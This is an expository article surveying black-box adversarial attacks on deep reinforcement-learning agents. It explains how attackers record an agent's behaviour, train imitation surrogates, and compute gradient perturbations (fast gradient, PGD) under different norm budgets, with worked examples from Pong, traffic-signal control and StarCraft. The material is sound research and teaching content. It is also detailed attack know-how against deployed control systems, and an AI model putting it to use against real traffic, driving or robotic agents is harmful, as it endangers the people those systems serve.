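# Black-box attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents through a learned surrogate, and why the perturbations can go unseen

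## What is attacked, and what the attacker can see and change

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions. The agent is the network together with the rule that turns its output into an action. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a video frame or a set of sensor readings, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, make simulated robots walk, drive cars and control traffic lights.

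An adversarial attack on a trained agent changes the network's input but not the network itself. Researchers have known since 2017 that small, calculated changes to an agent's observations can make it act badly. The most direct way to calculate such a change uses the gradients of the agent's own network, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input value. An outsider does not have these gradients, so in the attack described here, the attacker records what the agent under attack (the target agent) observes and does, trains a second network (the surrogate) on that record, and calculates the change from the surrogate's gradients. The attacker then applies the change to the target agent's observations.

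### How an agent plays Pong

Pong has been a standard test case since the earliest experiments. Two paddles bat a ball across the screen, and a player scores when the opponent misses. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) gave their agent three actions (up, down, stand still) and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 during play. In the Atari version, the agent receives a reward after every point and the first player to reach 21 wins, so its total reward for a game is between −21 and +21.

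The agent receives a processed version of the screen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) turned each frame grey, shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels, rescaled brightness to run from 0 to 1, and stacked the last four frames, a format that has since become standard. The frames are stacked because a single one shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Each new frame is one observation, and the network's input is the latest four, or 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers.

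The rule that maps this input to an action is the agent's policy, and the total reward the agent collects in an episode is its return. Training usually maximises a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the general definition. With γ = 0.99, the value Behzadan and Munir used, a point won a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point won now. Evaluations tend to omit the discount. Huang and colleagues averaged the undiscounted total over ten episodes, and in Pong the return is the score relative to the computer opponent.

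Value-based agents, one of two types, choose actions by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest value. For example, if the ball is dropping towards the lower corner, the network might output 0.7 for down, 0.1 for standing still and −0.5 for up, so the agent moves the paddle down.

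Policy-based agents output action probabilities directly, such as 90 per cent for "down". Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains two networks together, a critic that estimates how good each situation is and an actor that learns to favour actions the critic rates above that estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also limits how far each training update moves the policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that value-based methods do well with a small set of discrete actions, while policy-based methods extend naturally to continuous ones such as steering angles.

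Both kinds of agent reduce thousands of input values to a handful of numbers, and the attacker can exploit this. If altered pixels push the score for "down" below the score for "stand still", the paddle stops, which is called an action flip. A single flip is often harmless, for example when the ball is at the far side of the screen. The attacker usually wants to cause reward loss, a drop in the return of the whole episode.

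### Measuring the change

The perturbation is whatever the attacker adds to the observation. Take three pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, and suppose the attacker turns them into 0.53, 0.16 and 0.90. The perturbation is (+0.03, −0.04, 0). Three norms measure its size:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, ignoring signs: 0.04.
- The l1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring signs: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
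- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

The attacker's budget is an upper limit on one of these norms, and it means little unless the norm is specified. Shifting all 7,056 pixels of one Pong frame by 0.01 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01, an l2 norm of 0.84 and an l1 norm of about 70.6. Turning a single black pixel white and leaving the rest unchanged gives a value of 1 in all three norms. A faint haze over the whole screen and one bright dot therefore have similar l2 norms.

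The choice of norm also affects what the perturbation looks like. Huang and colleagues show two perturbations that made a DQN agent miss the ball in Pong. Under an l-infinity budget, the change was spread across many pixels in amounts so small that rounding to 8-bit image values erased it. Under an l1 budget, the optimal perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

### What the attacker can touch

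The attack happens at test time, after training has ended. At every step, the attacker reads the frame produced by the environment, adds a perturbation and passes the result to the agent. The agent acts on the altered frame, but the game continues from its true state, so a perturbation can do damage only by changing the agent's actions.

The attacker cannot change the agent's weights or rewards. Behzadan and Munir let their attacker change any pixel on the screen but not the score, and *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) assumes an attacker who can read every reward but cannot change any.

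Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, treat whatever the agent has already stored as fixed, so the attacker can change only the newest of the four stacked frames. A frame altered on arrival stays altered as it moves back through the stack, but the attacker cannot later alter one that arrived clean. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give two reasons for this restriction. The agent may have saved the clean frame before the attacker has finished calculating, and an attacker who could rewrite the agent's memory would not need carefully computed perturbations. They criticize earlier attacks for ignoring this restriction. The attacker also has little time, since at the capture rate they work with, 60 frames a second,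 a new frame arrives about every 17 milliseconds.

These attacks assume that the attacker can directly edit what the agent observes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that attackers usually cannot do this. A pedestrian can step into a self-driving car's view but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but cannot edit anyone else's orders. They therefore trained an opponent that had no such access and confused the target agent through its body movements alone. In one simulated robot game, this opponent never stood up but won 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent.

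Access to an agent's observations is easier to get when they are transmitted. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the agent runs. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare an attacker who can read and change observations to a man-in-the-middle on a network, and an attacker who can change observations but not read them to someone spoofing GPS or laser-ranging signals. As is typical of this literature, they do not ask how the attacker got this access.

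*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) shows how much damage can come just from being able to change an agent's inputs. In a simulated junction in Cologne, a PPO agent set the lights from reported queue lengths and waiting times. In the first three attacks described here, the attacker could only inflate the queues reported on one approach road. Average waiting time was about 5 seconds without an attack. An attacker using a surrogate raised it to 15 or 16 seconds, and one using the agent's own gradients raised it to about 17. Always reporting the longest permitted queue, which requires no knowledge of the agent, also raised it to about 17. When the attacker had the gradients and could alter every input in either direction, the wait rose to about 56 seconds.

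At this junction, then, the attacker's freedom to change the input mattered far more than its knowledge of the agent. The result may not carry over to images. The restricted attacker had two numbers to change, and reporting more cars was an obvious way to do harm. A Pong frame has 7,056 pixels, and it isn't obvious which changes would do harm, so a surrogate is more useful there.

### What the attacker can know

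A white-box attacker has the target agent's weights and gradients, and a black-box attacker does not. Black-box attackers otherwise differ a great deal, and have done so since the first experiments.

Behzadan and Munir showed in January 2017 that perturbations computed on one DQN also work on another, and they used them to corrupt an agent that was still learning. A month later Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training. The agents played four Atari games and were trained with DQN, A3C (the asynchronous parent of A2C) or TRPO (an earlier method that, like PPO, limits each policy update). For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They computed perturbations with the fast gradient method, using the target agent's own gradients in the white-box case and, in the black-box case,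 the gradients of another agent trained separately in the same environment.

The experiments covered two black-box settings. In one, the attacker knows the network architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and lacks only the random starting weights. In the other, the attacker does not know the algorithm or its settings either. As expected, attacks with full access did the most harm, followed by those using a surrogate trained with the same algorithm, then those using a surrogate trained with a different algorithm. Attacks using the different-algorithm surrogate still cut the return significantly in most games, especially at larger budgets, and under an l1 budget they nearly matched full access for most combinations of game and algorithm. However, all the agents shared the same network architecture and image format, so the attacker in the harder setting knew more than the description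 suggests.

Zhao and colleagues count such attacks as grey-box, because the attacker still has the training environment. They tabulated what earlier attacks required. The black-box entries, in Huang and colleagues' sense of the word, look like this:

| Attack | Weights | Architecture | Training algorithm | Training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, same algorithm | no | yes | yes | yes |
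| Huang and colleagues, different algorithm | no | yes | no | yes |
| Behzadan and Munir | no | no | yes | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | no | no | no | no |

The table's row for Behzadan and Munir matches their own threat model, although Zhao and colleagues write elsewhere in the same paper that this attacker could periodically sample the target's parameters and architecture. Behzadan and Munir did sample the target network at intervals, but in a preliminary test of whether a DQN is vulnerable.

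The meaning of "black-box" has not settled since. The survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reserves the term for attackers who see only inputs and outputs, and uses "grey-box" for those with any partial knowledge of the system's internals. By that definition, Huang and colleagues' first setting is not black-box. Checking what each attacker has access to is therefore safer than relying on the label.

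The table omits queries and recordings. An attacker queries an agent by giving it an input the attacker has chosen and observing the action it takes. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a black-box scenario in which the attacker is not allowed to query the agent. Zhao and colleagues also exclude queries, because they consider continuous querying infeasible in reinforcement learning. Their attacker only watches the agent. A passive recording requires no queries, but it contains only the situations the agent happened to encounter.

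Some recordings are more complete than others. Inkawhich and colleagues define four eavesdropping settings, named after the signals the attacker can read: states (S, here the observations), rewards (R) and actions (A). The attacker has no access to the environment in any of the four.

- In S the attacker sees only the stream of frames and can train a network to predict the next one.
- In SR the attacker also sees rewards and can learn to estimate how well the agent is doing.
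- In SA the attacker sees frames and actions, which is enough to train an imitation model, a surrogate that predicts the agent's next action.
- In SRA the attacker sees everything and can also work out which moments are worth attacking.

More recent work shows that attacks cannot be ranked on a single scale by how much knowledge they require. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on robot controllers that uses 20 recorded episodes per target and no queries, and the recordings need not come from the target agent. In that respect it requires less than the attack by Zhao and colleagues, but the attacker also needs a matching environment to practise in, which Zhao and colleagues do without. Andam and colleagues consider attackers who have too little information to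 build a surrogate. One of their attacks on teams of agents needs observations but no actions, and another needs neither.

Later work moved from retraining to imitation mainly because retraining requires access to the environment. Anyone can download an Atari emulator and train a second Pong agent, but a company's own simulator or factory floor is much harder to access, and Inkawhich and colleagues call the assumption of unbounded access "rather unrealistic". The attacker can't easily put together a substitute either, as one might collect photographs to imitate an image classifier, because in reinforcement learning each new observation depends on the current state and the agent's last action. Huang and colleagues themselves raised another weakness of retraining, which is that two agents trained for the same task may end up quite different internally, depending on how training went.

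An imitation model is fitted to the behaviour of the agent under attack and does not require the environment. The attacker needs only a log that pairs each observation with the action that followed.

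## Training a surrogate from the agent's recorded behaviour

The simplest surrogate is a classifier that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action the target agent could choose. The attacker trains it to predict the actions in the log. Attackers can use other methods if they can record more than actions or practise in the target's environment. All of these methods make the surrogate behave like the target, but the attacker needs the surrogate's gradients to resemble the target's, and logs don't contain the target's gradients.

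### Copying the actions

Inkawhich and colleagues let the target agent play, saved each observation with the action that followed, and trained a surrogate to imitate the agent by minimising cross-entropy. For one recorded step, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the surrogate gave to the action the agent took. If the agent moved its paddle down and the surrogate had given "down" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; at 0.1, it would be 2.30. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the average loss over all recorded steps. For continuous actions, the surrogate predicts a number instead of choosing between classes.

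The targets were DQN and PPO agents playing four Atari games. Because a black-box attacker would not know their architecture, the researchers gave the surrogate a different one, copied from an earlier and smaller DQN. They filled a buffer with 100,000 observation–action pairs, trained the surrogate on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated the process until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. They don't report the total number of steps recorded, but if an iteration is one batch, their settings imply about 5.3 million steps, or about 53 fills of the buffer.

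Training a surrogate takes a much shorter recording when the agent's input is smaller. Saleh and colleagues trained their traffic-light surrogate on two episodes, and Andam and colleagues used 5,000 steps for an imitation attack on teams of agents. The traffic controller's input was 16 numbers, and each agent in the team games received between 15 and 351, compared with 28,224 in an Atari agent's stack of frames.

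The quality of the log matters as well as its length. A DQN agent takes some actions at random while it is learning, and a surrogate cannot predict these from the observation. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker records an agent that has finished training and no longer explores.

### Copying the Q-values

An action label doesn't show how close the decision was. In the earlier Pong example, the agent's Q-values were 0.7 for down, 0.1 for standing still and −0.5 for up. The log would contain only "down", just as it would if the values had been 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68.

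*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a surrogate trained on the Q-values themselves. The approach adapts policy distillation, a technique for training one network to copy another. The attacker pairs each observation with the target's full list of Q-values, q, and minimises

Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / S(a)], with P = softmax(q/τ),

where the sum runs over the actions a and S is the surrogate's own probability distribution. Softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

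The temperature τ controls how much information about the agent's ranking of actions the label keeps. At τ = 1, the Q-values above become probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, so the surrogate also learns that standing still was the second-best choice. At τ = 0.1, "down" has a probability of 0.998, and the label contains little more information than the chosen action alone.

This method needs more access than copying actions does. An agent normally sends out only its chosen action, so an eavesdropper cannot record its Q-values. The paper therefore lists the attack as black-box but dependent on queries, and those queries must return a score for every action.

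The researchers tested the attack in five environments, using surrogates with the same architecture as the target and surrogates with a different one. In TORCS, a driving simulator, perturbations computed on either kind of surrogate did more damage than those computed on an independently trained agent. The comparison is uneven because distillation required querying the target, while the independently trained agent required the training environment but no queries.

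### Adding rewards and a copy of the environment

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* borrows a method called deep Q-learning from demonstrations. Its developers wanted to give a new agent a head start by training it on an expert's recordings before it practised for itself. Here the expert is the target agent. The attacker records each observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation, and trains a surrogate that outputs Q-values. The loss has four parts:

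J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

The λ factors set the weight of each part.

- J_DQ is the ordinary Q-learning loss. It penalises the gap between the Q-value of the recorded action and the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action.
- J_n makes the same comparison over ten steps, using ten recorded rewards.
- J_E is the imitation loss, max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E). Here a_E is the action the target took, and l is a margin equal to 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other.
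- J_L2 penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small log.

Suppose the surrogate's Q-values are again 0.7 for "down" and 0.1 and −0.5 for the other two actions, and the target moved down. Adding the margin of 0.8 to the other two values gives 0.9 and 0.3, so the imitation loss is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. "Down" already ranks first, but the loss reaches zero only when its Q-value is at least 0.8 higher than every other action's. The two reward terms tie the Q-values to the rewards the target received.

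The surrogate first trains for 5,000 steps on the recordings alone. It then plays in the attacker's own copy of the environment and adds this experience to its training data, which still includes the target's recordings. A short log is enough for an attacker who has such a copy. The experiments used 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of agents playing CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. At 500 steps per episode, that works out to two, five or ten full-length episodes.

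The targets were trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2, an implementation of PPO. After 100,000 training steps, the surrogates had not reached an optimal policy but were good enough to attack all three targets. Perturbations generally transferred more often when the log was longer. CartPole is an easy test because the agent receives only four numbers and chooses between two actions, so these results are not evidence that 1,000 observations would be enough for an agent that plays from images.

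### Predicting from the agent's history

Zhao and colleagues do without rewards, Q-values and the environment. Their attacker records observations and actions, as in plain imitation, but gives the surrogate a stretch of recent history along with the current observation. The target may base its decisions on earlier frames, and the attacker does not know how many. The model is

f(A_{t−1}, S_{t−1}, s_t) → (a_t, a_{t+1}, …),

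where A_{t−1} is the sequence of past actions, S_{t−1} the sequence of past observations and s_t the current observation. The output is either the next action or the next ten. Models that turn one sequence into another in this way are called sequence-to-sequence models and are familiar from machine translation.

Each of the three inputs has its own branch of the network, called a head. In the Atari version, past frames pass through six convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and then three LSTM layers, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Past actions pass through two LSTM layers, and the current frame passes through five separate convolutional layers with no LSTM. The network copies each head's output once for every action it has to predict, adds the outputs of the three heads together, and passes the sum to a final layer that outputs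 the actions.

Zhao and colleagues had to change the heads from game to game. In the preprint, they say they tuned the heads by hand, but in the published version they describe a grid search, which systematically tries combinations of settings. They treat training as classification but do not name the loss, which would usually be cross-entropy.

They recorded 500 episodes, shuffled the data, and kept 10 per cent for testing. To choose the length of the history, they tried every value from 0 to 50, trained a model with each for five epochs (passes through the data) instead of the full 500, and kept the length that predicted the test data best. This shortcut works because good and bad lengths already give different results early in training. The 51 candidates still took 255 epochs in total, about half as many as the final training run (calculated from their settings).

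The resulting surrogates predicted the actions of DQN agents with the following accuracy:

| Game | Actions predicted | Accuracy | History length chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | next one | 93% | 50 |
| CartPole | next ten | 83% | 50 |
| Space Invaders | next one | 86% | 10 |
| Space Invaders | next ten | 82% | 5 |
| Pong | next one | 97% | 2 |
| Pong | next ten | 97% | 10 |

These figures are high, though random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole. Space Invaders was the hardest game to predict, and the researchers suggest that the agent interacts with its environment in more complex ways there. The ten-action models are somewhat less accurate in two of the three games, but they let the attacker choose a perturbation now to try to change an action several steps later.

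The history lengths are harder to interpret. The search for CartPole settled on 50, the longest value allowed, so an even longer history might have done better. But the four standard CartPole readings, which are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, describe the situation completely, so an agent that receives them doesn't need past readings. The surrogate may be learning patterns in the agent's earlier actions instead of how the agent responds to the current readings.

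The attacker can alter only the current observation, so if the surrogate's prediction depends mostly on the history, the gradient with respect to that observation is of little use. Using the history also delays the attack, because the attacker must first observe enough steps to fill the surrogate's input.

### Imitating a team

Each agent in a team receives its own observations, so the attacker needs a surrogate for every agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, present AdapAM, a method that trains these surrogates by generative adversarial imitation. For each agent, the attacker trains a surrogate network, which chooses actions, against a discriminator network, which scores pairs of observations and actions. The discriminator learns to distinguish the target's pairs from the surrogate's, and the surrogate learns to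 produce pairs that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the target's.

At each step, another network selects which agent to attack and which action to force on it. The attacker then uses that agent's surrogate to compute a perturbation and adds it to the agent's observation.

Chen and colleagues call their setting strict black-box because the attacker never sees the targets' weights, architecture or training algorithm and can change only observations during the attack. While preparing the attack, however, the attacker can take over an agent's actions, and the network that selects the victim is trained on the team's rewards and the state of the whole environment. Andam and colleagues therefore list the attack as needing access to observations, actions, rewards and the environment.

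The researchers tested AdapAM in eight team environments, attacking at every step. In the StarCraft battle 8m, the team's win rate fell from 100 per cent to 0 and its average reward from 20 to 9.57. The win rate fell by the same amount in both football scenarios. Larger teams were less affected. In 27m_vs_30m, where 27 units fight 30, the win rate fell from 94 to 28 per cent. Training the team to withstand attacks made little difference, and in 8m the team trained this way also lost every game.

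Adding random noise to every agent's observations came close to these results, and did slightly more harm in the two largest battles. AdapAM's main advantage was needing smaller changes to fewer agents. It altered one agent's observation at a time, with perturbations whose l-infinity norms were between 0.10 and 0.19, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for the noise. A detector that looks for abnormal actions also scored lower against AdapAM, at 0.36 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect detection, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 against the noise.

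These results are for the method as a whole. They do not show how closely the surrogates matched the targets, or how much of the damage came from good surrogates rather than from attacking the right agent at the right moment.

An attacker can also use a log without training a surrogate. Andam and colleagues trained a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searched for perturbations that made the prediction as wrong as possible, aiming to give the agents conflicting pictures of the same situation. They compared plain imitation with this attack and with another that adds fixed patterns without reading any data. In six of ten tasks in a food-gathering game, at least one of these two attacks matched or beat imitation. In five of six StarCraft battles, the prediction-based attack beat imitation at many budgets.

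The imitation model was trained on only 5,000 steps and might have improved with more. The alternative also requires teammates whose observations overlap or are correlated, so it can't be used to attack an agent without teammates.

### Situations missing from the log

A good Pong agent rarely leaves its paddle in the wrong corner, so a log of its play contains few frames like this. A successful attack produces many of them, because changing a few actions leaves the paddle far from the ball. The surrogate then has to predict the agent's actions in positions that its training data barely covered. If a prediction is wrong, the attacker may use the whole budget to steer the agent away from an action it was not going to take.

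This does not show up in accuracy on held-out data. Zhao and colleagues took their held-out 10 per cent from the same undisturbed games as the rest, so a score of 97 per cent measures how well the surrogate predicts normal play.

They observe that their attacks weaken after the start, and propose this mismatch as the reason. They compare it to a familiar problem in imitation learning, where a model trained to copy a human driver makes a small mistake, ends up somewhere the driver never went, and makes a larger mistake there. In the attack, the surrogate never controls anything. The perturbations push the target off course instead, so the more the attack succeeds, the less the surrogate's training data applies.

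This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers do not report how accurate the surrogate was during the attack. Altered frames also build up in the target's stack of recent images, and a recording of normal play does not show how the agent responds to them.

The gap is especially a problem for an attacker who wants to force one particular bad action, because an attacker who has never seen the agent take that action has little basis for deciding which bad action to aim for. Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how the agent recovers from its mistakes may limit the attack.

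Querying the target in these unusual positions would fill the gap, but passive attackers cannot do that. An attacker with a copy of the environment can let the surrogate practise there, as in Q-learning from demonstrations, and learn from its mistakes. But the surrogate then learns which action earns the most reward after a mistake, while the attacker needs to know which action the target would take. These may differ, because a target that has rarely been in such positions may act badly in them.

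Another option is to train on attacked play. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, alternate between fitting a model of the reward the target collects while under attack and improving the network that generates the perturbations. This requires interaction with the environment, which they reduce by training another model to simulate it. A passive attacker who can still read the target's observations and actions during an attack could more simply add those steps to the log and train again. Zhao and colleagues train their surrogate once, before the attack starts.

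### Why accuracy does not guarantee similar gradients

Even in situations the log covers well, a surrogate can predict every action correctly and still have gradients that are useless for an attack. Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which happen to be equal at every recorded step. The target moves down whenever x₁ is positive, and the surrogate has learned to predict "down" whenever x₂ is positive, so its accuracy on the log is 100 per cent. If each network's score for "down" is the number it relies on, the target's gradient is (1, 0) and the surrogate's is (0, 1). An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient will change only x₂, which has no effect on the target's action.

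In Pong, a surrogate could predict many of the agent's moves from the position of the opponent's paddle, because the computer opponent tends to follow the ball. The attacker would then alter pixels around the wrong paddle. A low imitation loss cannot rule this out, because the loss measures agreement only on recorded observations. The surrogate's gradient describes how its output changes as the input moves away from those observations, often in directions that normal play never takes.

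Inkawhich and colleagues write down what the attacker would ideally minimise, which is the average over many inputs of

‖∇ₓJ_surrogate − c∇ₓJ_target‖.

Each ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that network's loss with respect to the input. The constant c allows the gradients to differ in length, since the attacker mainly needs them to point in the same direction. Training on this objective requires the target's gradients, and an attacker who had those would not need a surrogate. The working assumption is that a network trained on a related task will come to rely on similar features of the input.

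Maps of which parts of the screen most affected each network's output in the submarine game Seaquest offer some visual support for this. A second agent retrained in the environment had a map very similar to the target's. Among the surrogates trained only on recordings, the imitation model's map was generally the closest. This is a comparison by eye, illustrated with one game, and it does not measure how well the gradients agree.

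Some recent work does not try to make the surrogate match the target's outputs. Fan and colleagues attack robot controllers using a surrogate policy that they train while inferring safety limits from demonstrations of safe behaviour. A separate model estimates which actions would lead towards violating those limits, and the surrogate converts that estimate into a change to the observation.

A surrogate that predicts poorly can also be good enough for an attack. Saleh and colleagues trained one traffic-light surrogate on the controller's full input and another on the data from a single approach road. The first predicted the controller's choices with 99 per cent accuracy and the second with 79 per cent. When the attacker could add ten fake cars per lane, attacks using the more accurate surrogate raised the average wait to 16.7 seconds, compared with 15.4 for the other. With twenty fake cars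 per lane, the less accurate surrogate produced a slightly longer wait, 27.2 seconds compared with 26.7. However, this attacker could only inflate two numbers, so the attack needed very little information from the surrogate's gradient.

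## Computing a perturbation from the surrogate's gradients

An attacker can compute a perturbation with the same kind of gradient calculation used to train a network. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them and reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation, and changes the observation to increase the loss. For a Pong surrogate that reads four stacked frames, this gradient has 28,224 entries, one per input value.

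### A loss without a correct answer

The loss compares the surrogate's output with a label, but frames from a live game aren't labeled with a correct action. The attacker can't use the target's actual choice either, because the perturbation must be in place before the target acts. Huang and colleagues therefore use the network's own preferred action as the label (a pseudo-label), assuming that a trained policy usually prefers a good action. If the surrogate gives "down" the highest probability, p, the loss is −ln p. The attacker raises this loss to make "down" less likely and doesn't need any particular action to replace it.

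An attacker who cares which action the agent takes can change the loss. To disrupt traffic in general, Saleh and colleagues used the surrogate's preferred light phase as the pseudo-label. For a selfish attacker, they used the logarithm of the total probability of all phases that serve the attacker's road. Raising that quantity steers the controller towards those phases.

If a surrogate predicts numbers and its own prediction serves as the label, the error and its gradient are both zero. Inkawhich and colleagues, who attacked through a network that predicts the next frame, avoided this by adding a small constant to the label.

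Value-based surrogates have a similar problem. A DQN takes the action with the largest Q-value, which is equivalent to giving that action a probability of 1 and the others 0. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters which Q-value is largest, so the probabilities stay at 1 and 0, and the gradient is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues solve this by passing the Q-values through a softmax with a temperature of 1. In the earlier Pong example, this gives "down" a probability of 0.54, so the loss is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62. Changing a pixel so that the gap between "down" and the alternatives narrows now raises the loss, so the gradient for that pixel is no longer zero. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the gradient, and the agent still takes the action with the largest Q-value. An imitation model trained with cross-entropy already outputs probabilities and needs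 no conversion.

Softmax gradients can still vanish if the scores are far apart. With two actions and a gap of 20, the second action has a probability of about two in a billion, and the gradient is similarly small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found this problem in image classifiers, where one training method had raised the average size of the scores from 5.8 to 482. They avoided this problem by taking the gradient of the scores themselves, before the softmax. An attacker can do the same with a surrogate.

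### One step under three budgets

The fast gradient method treats the loss as a linear function of the observation. If g is the gradient, a perturbation η raises the loss by approximately g · η, the sum of each input's change multiplied by its gradient. The best perturbation then depends only on how the attacker measures size. For an input with d values, Huang and colleagues give these solutions:

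- **l-infinity budget of ε:** η = ε sign(g). Every value moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
- **l2 budget of ε√d:** η = ε√d · g/‖g‖₂. Every value moves in proportion to its gradient.
- **l1 budget of εd:** the attacker takes the values in order of gradient size, ignoring signs, and pushes each to the end of its range until the budget runs out.

A perturbation that changes every value by ε has an l2 norm of ε√d and an l1 norm of εd, so the factors √d and d make the budgets comparable. Inkawhich and colleagues leave out √d, so their ε is the l2 norm itself. For a full Atari stack, √d is 168, so ε = 0.01 gives an l2 budget of 1.68 with the factor and 0.01 without it.

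The three perturbations look different on a Pong frame. Under an l-infinity budget, a pixel that barely affects the output changes as much as the most important one, which produces a faint change over much of the frame. Zhao and colleagues show a Pong perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.01 and an l2 norm of 0.62. If every altered pixel changed by the full 0.01, the perturbation altered about 3,840 of the 7,056 pixels, or 54 per cent (calculated from their figures).

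An l2 budget limits the overall size of a perturbation, so large changes to unimportant pixels leave less for the important ones. In Inkawhich and colleagues' images of Pong, the l2 perturbations are concentrated near the ball and paddles, though less tightly when computed from the next-frame predictor.

Under an l1 budget, the attacker strongly alters a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. With ε = 0.001 and a full stack of frames, the budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. If those pixels are close together, they can form a false ball, as in Huang and colleagues' example. The budget does not measure how visible the changes are to a person.

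### An example with four inputs

Suppose a surrogate reads four numbers and chooses between "down" and "up" using two linear scores:

down = 2x₁ + x₃ − x₄

up = x₂ − x₃ + 3x₄

For the observation (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), the surrogate's scores are 1.2 for "down" and 1.0 for "up", so "down" becomes the pseudo-label. The softmax gives "down" a probability of 0.55, and the loss is 0.60.

With two actions, the gradient of the loss is the probability of the other action, here 0.45, multiplied by the difference between the two sets of weights. Subtracting the weights for "down" from those for "up" gives (−2, 1, −2, 4), so the gradient is (−0.90, 0.45, −0.90, 1.80). Dividing by its l2 norm gives the direction (−0.4, 0.2, −0.4, 0.8).

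With an l2 budget of 0.05, the perturbation is 0.05 times this direction, or (−0.02, 0.01, −0.02, 0.04). The altered observation is (0.48, 0.41, 0.58, 0.44). The score for "down" falls to 1.10 and the score for "up" rises to 1.15, so the surrogate's action changes from "down" to "up". The loss rises to 0.72.

Setting ε to 0.025 in Huang and colleagues' formulas gives the same l2 budget and makes the other two norms comparable:

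| Budget | Perturbation | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| l-infinity, 0.025 | (−0.025, 0.025, −0.025, 0.025) | 1.10 | 1.125 |
| l2, 0.05 | (−0.02, 0.01, −0.02, 0.04) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| l1, 0.1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.1) | 1.10 | 1.30 |

All three perturbations flip the action. Raising every input by 0.025 also has an l2 norm of 0.05, but it would leave the action unchanged. It narrows the gap between the scores only from 0.2 to 0.175, because the effects of the different inputs on the gap largely cancel out.

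A Pong frame has far more inputs, so even much smaller changes can add up. If each of 7,056 pixels shifts the gap between two scores by 0.0001 in the same direction, the gap shifts by about 0.7 in total. A real network is not linear, but Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions, so a single step often works.

### Repeated steps

Where the network curves, the gradient at the original observation becomes less accurate as the input moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. Under an l-infinity budget, the update is

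x_{k+1} = Proj[x_k + α sign(∇ₓJ(x_k, a))],

where x₀ is usually the clean observation, α is the step size and a is the pseudo-label. As *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) explains, the projection brings an input that has left the budget back inside it. For an l-infinity budget, this means trimming any value that has moved more than ε from its original level. For an l2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its norm equals the limit. The label should stay fixed throughout. If the attacker updated it after the action flipped, the next step would push the surrogate away from the new action, possibly back towards the old one.

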